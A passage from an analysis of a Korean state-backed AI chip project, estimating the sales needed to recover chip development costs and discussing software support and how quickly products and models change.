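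| Product | Chips a year | Time to reach 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| All Hyundai and Kia cars | 7 million | 7 months |
| Genesis cars only | 200,000 | 20 years |
| LG appliances | 1 million | 4 years |
| Humanoid robots | 10,000 | 400 years |
| Collaborative arms | 5,000 | 800 years |
| Military drones | 1,000 | 4,000 years |

Even the world market for factory robots would be too small at this margin. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. At that rate, robot makers would need more than seven years to use 4 million chips, even if every new robot had the same chip.

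Robot chips can sell for much more than appliance chips. With a margin of 1 million won per chip, the designer would need only 80,000 sales to recover the 80 billion won development cost, which would take eight years at 10,000 humanoids a year. If the state pays 64 percent of that cost, the companies can recover their share in about three years. A next chip without state help would cost them the full 80 billion won, nearly three times what they paid for the first.

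The appliance chips are the most likely to recover their development costs. Based on the budget 김 reports, each design costs about 47 billion won to develop, of which companies pay about 17 billion. At 20,000 won per chip, the companies would recover their share after 850,000 chips, fewer than LG used in 2025.

These calculations leave out interest. If the companies spend the 80 billion won around 2028 and earn it back around 2032, interest of 8 percent a year raises the amount they need to about 109 billion won, which would require selling about 5.4 million chips.

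### Software support after the launch

Kim Yong-seok sees software as the chip designers' main weakness. An NPU needs a compiler, which translates a trained model into instructions for the chip; a runtime, which schedules the work and manages memory; and drivers, which connect the chip to the operating system. Many Korean designers lack the staff to develop all three, and Kim Yong-seok partly blames universities for training too few system software engineers.

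A small gap in this software can waste much of the chip's speed. Suppose an NPU is 50 times as fast as the general-purpose processor beside it, but its compiler can't handle operations that make up 5 percent of the model's work. The slower processor has to do those:

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 50) ≈ 14

The product then runs the model only about 14 times as fast as the general-purpose processor alone. Adding compiler support for the missing operations could help more than designing a new NPU.

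The designer also has to fix security faults and support new models for as long as the product is in use. Twenty engineers at 100 million won a year each would cost 20 billion won over ten years, equal to the margin on another million appliance chips. The project pays for driving software during development, but its funding ends in 2030, when most customers will just be starting to need support. Manufacturers will want to know that Mobilint or HyperAccel will still be in business in 2040.

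Kim Yong-seok suggests university courses that use FuriosaAI or DeepX boards and are taught by people from those companies. Many students now learn on Nvidia chips, and these courses could slowly train engineers who know Korean ones. A student who starts in 2027 could finish a four-year degree in 2031, too late to help with the first versions of the project's chips.

### Products that change faster than the plan

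LG presented the LG8111 in 2022 but was already using the DQ-C by July 2023, which shows how quickly appliance plans can change. The project's manufacturers, however, are writing specifications now for chips due in 2030.

The models the chips run may change even faster. If the language model a home hub needs doubled in size every 18 months, it would grow from 3 billion parameters in early 2027 to about 19 billion four years later. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 9.5 gigabytes instead of 1.5. Memory that delivers 68 gigabytes per second could then support only about 7 tokens per second, down from 45. LG could fit more memory next to the chip, but faster memory might require a new memory connection, and so a new chip. Smaller models are also getting better, so the growth may be slower than in this example.

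Designers can leave room for change, for example with an NPU that can run many kinds of model and a memory connection faster than the first product needs. But spare capacity makes the chip larger and more expensive, which is hard to justify in a washing machine. The strategy committee could also update specifications at its yearly review, if the layout is not yet finished.

The appliance chip that the ministry moved forward by at least a year has the shortest wait between specification and product. It also runs simple tasks such as speech recognition, which change more slowly than the models in a humanoid. The car and humanoid chips have neither advantage, and their buyers can get newer Nvidia chips in the meantime.
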